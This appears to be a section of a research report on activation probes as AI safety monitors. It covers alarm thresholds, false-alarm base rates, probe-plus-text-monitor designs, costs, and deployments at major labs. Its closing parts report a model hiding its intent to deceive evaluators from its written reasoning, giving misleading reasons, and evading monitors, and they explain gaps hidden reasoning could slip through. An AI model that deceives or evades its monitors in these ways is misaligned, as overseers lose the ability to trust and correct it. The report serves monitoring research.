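A developer with a working probe still has to decide how to use its score. Schulz distinguishes two uses of monitoring in a safety argument. In an audit before release, researchers search a limited number of test runs for signs of bad intent, and people can read the evidence. In deployment, the monitor has to stop harmful actions as they happen, across far more traffic than people could check. An audit can therefore use slow readouts and tolerate some false alarms. A live monitor needs a rule for deciding from thousands of activations whether to raise a flag, and another for what happens after it does.

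### From activations to an alarm

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read one layer in the middle of the model, score every token of the prompt and pool the scores into a single number.

The pooling rule matters most when the harmful part of a text is short. The table compares four rules on two hypothetical 1,000-token prompts in which ordinary tokens score −2. One prompt has ten consecutive tokens that score 5, and the other has a single stray token that scores 5. The moving average at each token is half that token's score plus half the previous average, and the moving-average rule uses the highest value.

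| Pooling rule | Ten high tokens in a row | One stray high token |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | −1.93 | −1.99 |
| Highest moving average | 4.99 | 1.50 |
| Highest average of any ten neighbouring tokens | 5.00 | −1.30 |
| Highest single token | 5.00 | 5.00 |

With an alarm threshold of 0, averaging all the tokens misses the run of ten, while the moving average and the single-token rule catch it but also raise an alarm over the stray token. Only the ten-token window distinguishes the two prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected uses windows of this length, with learned attention weights inside each window. Ordinary attention probes raised too many false alarms on long prompts. Training on long prompts instead gave similar results but cost more than ten times as much.

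Hidden reasoning would need different settings. A ten-token window would average all six of a Coconut model's latent vectors together, and averaging them made the MoralChain probe less accurate. The positions a probe reads also matter. In the esports experiment, a monitor that looked for the calculation in the response would have looked too late. The Gemini probes read only what the user wrote, so they would miss reasoning that happens during the response. Kramár and colleagues leave probes on the model's output to future work.

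The threshold sets the balance between missed cases and false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs to minimise a weighted sum of the two error rates, giving the most weight to false alarms on harmless prompts. They tested it on kinds of prompts they had not used to choose it.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that a high AUROC does not make a valid alarm. The developer also has to establish what a single alarm refers to, whether the data support the threshold, and whether the threshold carries over to new settings. The false-alarm rate can depend heavily on whether an alarm refers to a token or a whole trace. If its errors were independent, a probe that wrongly flags one token in 10,000 would raise a false alarm on 18 per cent of harmless traces of 2,000 tokens. Supporting a strict threshold also takes a lot of data. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one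 harmless trace in 10,000 triggers an alarm, a developer would need to test about 30,000 harmless traces and see no alarms.

### When harm is rare

Even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms if harmful reasoning is rare. Suppose a developer monitors one million traces, 100 of which are harmful, and the probe catches 95 per cent of those 100.

| Harmless traces flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are true |
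|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Both probes could have an AUROC above 0.99. Many results in earlier sections would look much worse on this measure. For example, when reasoning looked safe but the response was harmful, the probes of Chrabąszcz and colleagues caught about 40 per cent of cases while flagging 5 per cent of harmless ones. Here that would mean about 40 true alarms and 49,995 false ones.

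How much false alarms matter depends on what an alarm triggers. If each alarm sends the trace to another automated check, 10,000 false alarms mean rechecking one per cent of the traffic. The same number would make the monitor unusable if each alarm suspended an account or woke a security team.

### Adding a text monitor

Most practical designs use a low-compute probe first and a language model second. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes itself as the first work to combine them this way for monitoring. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower one pass, prompts that score above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model classifies the rest. When the language model classified 8 per cent of prompts, the combination made fewer errors than either method alone, although the error bars were wide.

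The second check helps most when its errors are independent of the probe's. Suppose a text monitor catches 90 per cent of harmful traces and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. If the errors are independent, requiring both monitors to raise an alarm leaves about 86 true alarms and 100 false ones, compared with 95 and 9,999 from the probe alone. If both monitors wrongly flag the same harmless traces, all 9,999 false alarms remain. Acting when either monitor raises an alarm would, with independent errors, miss only one harmful trace in 200 but raise nearly 20,000 false alarms.

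Some evidence suggests that probes and text classifiers make different mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that probes seem to pick up signals that separate text classifiers miss, and that combining the two improves detection of jailbreak attempts. However, both monitors in that work had a harmful text to judge.

If all 100 harmful traces in the example did their harmful reasoning over dots, the text monitor might flag them no more often than it flags harmless traces, which is 1 per cent of the time. Requiring both monitors to flag a trace would then keep about one of the probe's 95 true alarms and dismiss the other 94. A developer looking for hidden reasoning would need a second check that also reads activations, such as a slower decoder that answers in words. Its errors might be less independent of the probe's than the text monitor's are, because it would read the same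 activations as the probe.

Alternatively, a developer could treat disagreement between the probe and the text as the signal. A probe that flags clean text may have detected reasoning that the text leaves out, as in the experiments where probes still caught cheating after the models had learned to fool a text monitor. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes examples from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. Natural language autoencoders applied to the activations found an intention to deceive a suspected evaluator, which the written reasoning never mentioned.

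In the example with hidden reasoning, though, the probe would flag 94 harmful traces and about 9,900 harmless ones that the text monitor didn't flag. Disagreement is therefore a reason to examine a trace more closely, not to block it. A sudden increase in disagreements might be more informative, but it could also mean that an update had made the probe unreliable.

### Access and cost

Only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so outside evaluators of a closed model depend on its developer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates the access they currently get. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version and could see its chain of thought for two of them. Companies testing the safeguards learned which stage had blocked a request. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that up to 80 per cent of reasoning summaries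 were missing in long cybersecurity tests. None of this access lets an evaluator train a probe or check the developer's probe.

Outsiders can't reuse a probe trained on another model, because activation patterns differ between models. OpenAI, for example, has to train its classifiers separately for each model. Outsiders can develop methods on open-weight models, and Anthropic has released trained natural language autoencoders for two such models. For a closed model, the developer could run an outsider's test cases and return only the probe scores, but the outsider would have to trust that the scores came from the deployed model.

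Running a probe takes very little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway. Checking everything with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of a service. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor. Their combination of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Decoders that answer in words are much more expensive to run. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's version reads one layer at a time, and the company plans to use it in pre-release audits.

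Activations also take a lot of storage. The model that Fang and Marks trained has 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number, each layer takes about 16 kilobytes per token. A trace of 10,000 tokens would need 164 megabytes for one layer and 13 gigabytes for all 80, while the text would fit in roughly 40 kilobytes. For a million such traces, one layer would take 164 terabytes.

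A live monitor doesn't need to store activations, because it can discard them after calculating its score. A developer that keeps the text and the old weights can apply a new probe to old traces by running the model on them again. The developer can't do this for customers whose contracts forbid keeping the text, as OpenAI's zero-data-retention agreements do.

### What developers say they run

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all use activation monitors in deployed models, mainly to detect misuse.

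Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. On their test sets, the best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro used as classifiers, and better than the smaller Flash Lite. These research results on chosen datasets don't measure how the deployed probes perform on real traffic. The researchers also found that the probes did little to stop attackers who adapted to them.

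Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that, on a fixed set of attacks, probes were about as robust as small text classifiers and required negligible compute. *AI safety at the frontier*, a monthly digest of research papers, says that Anthropic has deployed a system in which a probe screens traffic first.

OpenAI introduced activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra and kept them for GPT-6 Astra. If the activations suggest that the model is about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the output while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. The output then resumes or stops. Activation classifiers also help sort conversations by topic, and those about biology or cybersecurity go to a reasoning model for review. OpenAI reports performance for this two-stage system as a whole, so the results don't show how much the activations contribute.

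OpenAI also monitors Astra for misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that no user asked for. This is closer to what an overseer of hidden reasoning would want, but the monitor works from text, reading the chain of thought, the model's actions and the conversation. It can pause or end a conversation when it detects something serious. Because it runs alongside the model's work, a harmful action can take effect before the monitor responds. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this monitoring uses significant computing power.

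### GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought

This reliance on text matters because OpenAI found Astra's chain of thought substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models. In OpenAI's tests, a second model acted as the monitor and answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. When the monitor was given only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. It did better on Astra than on Sol when given only actions and outputs, but generally worse when given everything.

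Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some empty or nearly empty, that left out evidence the monitor needed. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but it remained in two tests because planted information shifted Astra's answers while its chain of thought gave a reason that seemed unrelated to that information.

Astra can also do more than GPT-5.6 Sol without a chain of thought. AISI estimates that, under this condition, Astra solves half of the competition mathematics problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautions that the estimate may be too high if Astra saw some of the problems in training. Astra's ability to solve these problems weakens the first part of Schulz's safety argument, that the model needs its chain of thought for dangerous tasks.

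Astra also has more control over what it writes. In chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, it followed instructions about style or content 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When told not to think about a quiz question, it described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. The question may have needed only recall, so the example doesn't show that Astra reasoned covertly while writing the description. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to.

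OpenAI did not find steganographic reasoning in its test of Astra. It told the model to secretly solve mathematics problems during programming tasks, choosing problems that Astra needs at least 1,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions always detected the mathematics. OpenAI concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks Astra can do without a chain of thought. However, AISI estimates that the range of such tasks has grown considerably.

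The cause of the change is still unclear. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, discusses rumours that Astra loops its layers, but OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. OpenAI is also fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought during training. The increase in control correlates with the increase in what Astra can do without written reasoning.

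None of the three developers appears to claim that its activation monitors cover reasoning done over filler tokens, hidden in innocent-looking text or carried out in latent vectors. OpenAI's evidence about steganographic reasoning comes from text monitors. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives to chain-of-thought monitoring that it is investigating. It also says it will not accept further loss of monitorability beyond a limit, which it has not yet published, unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.
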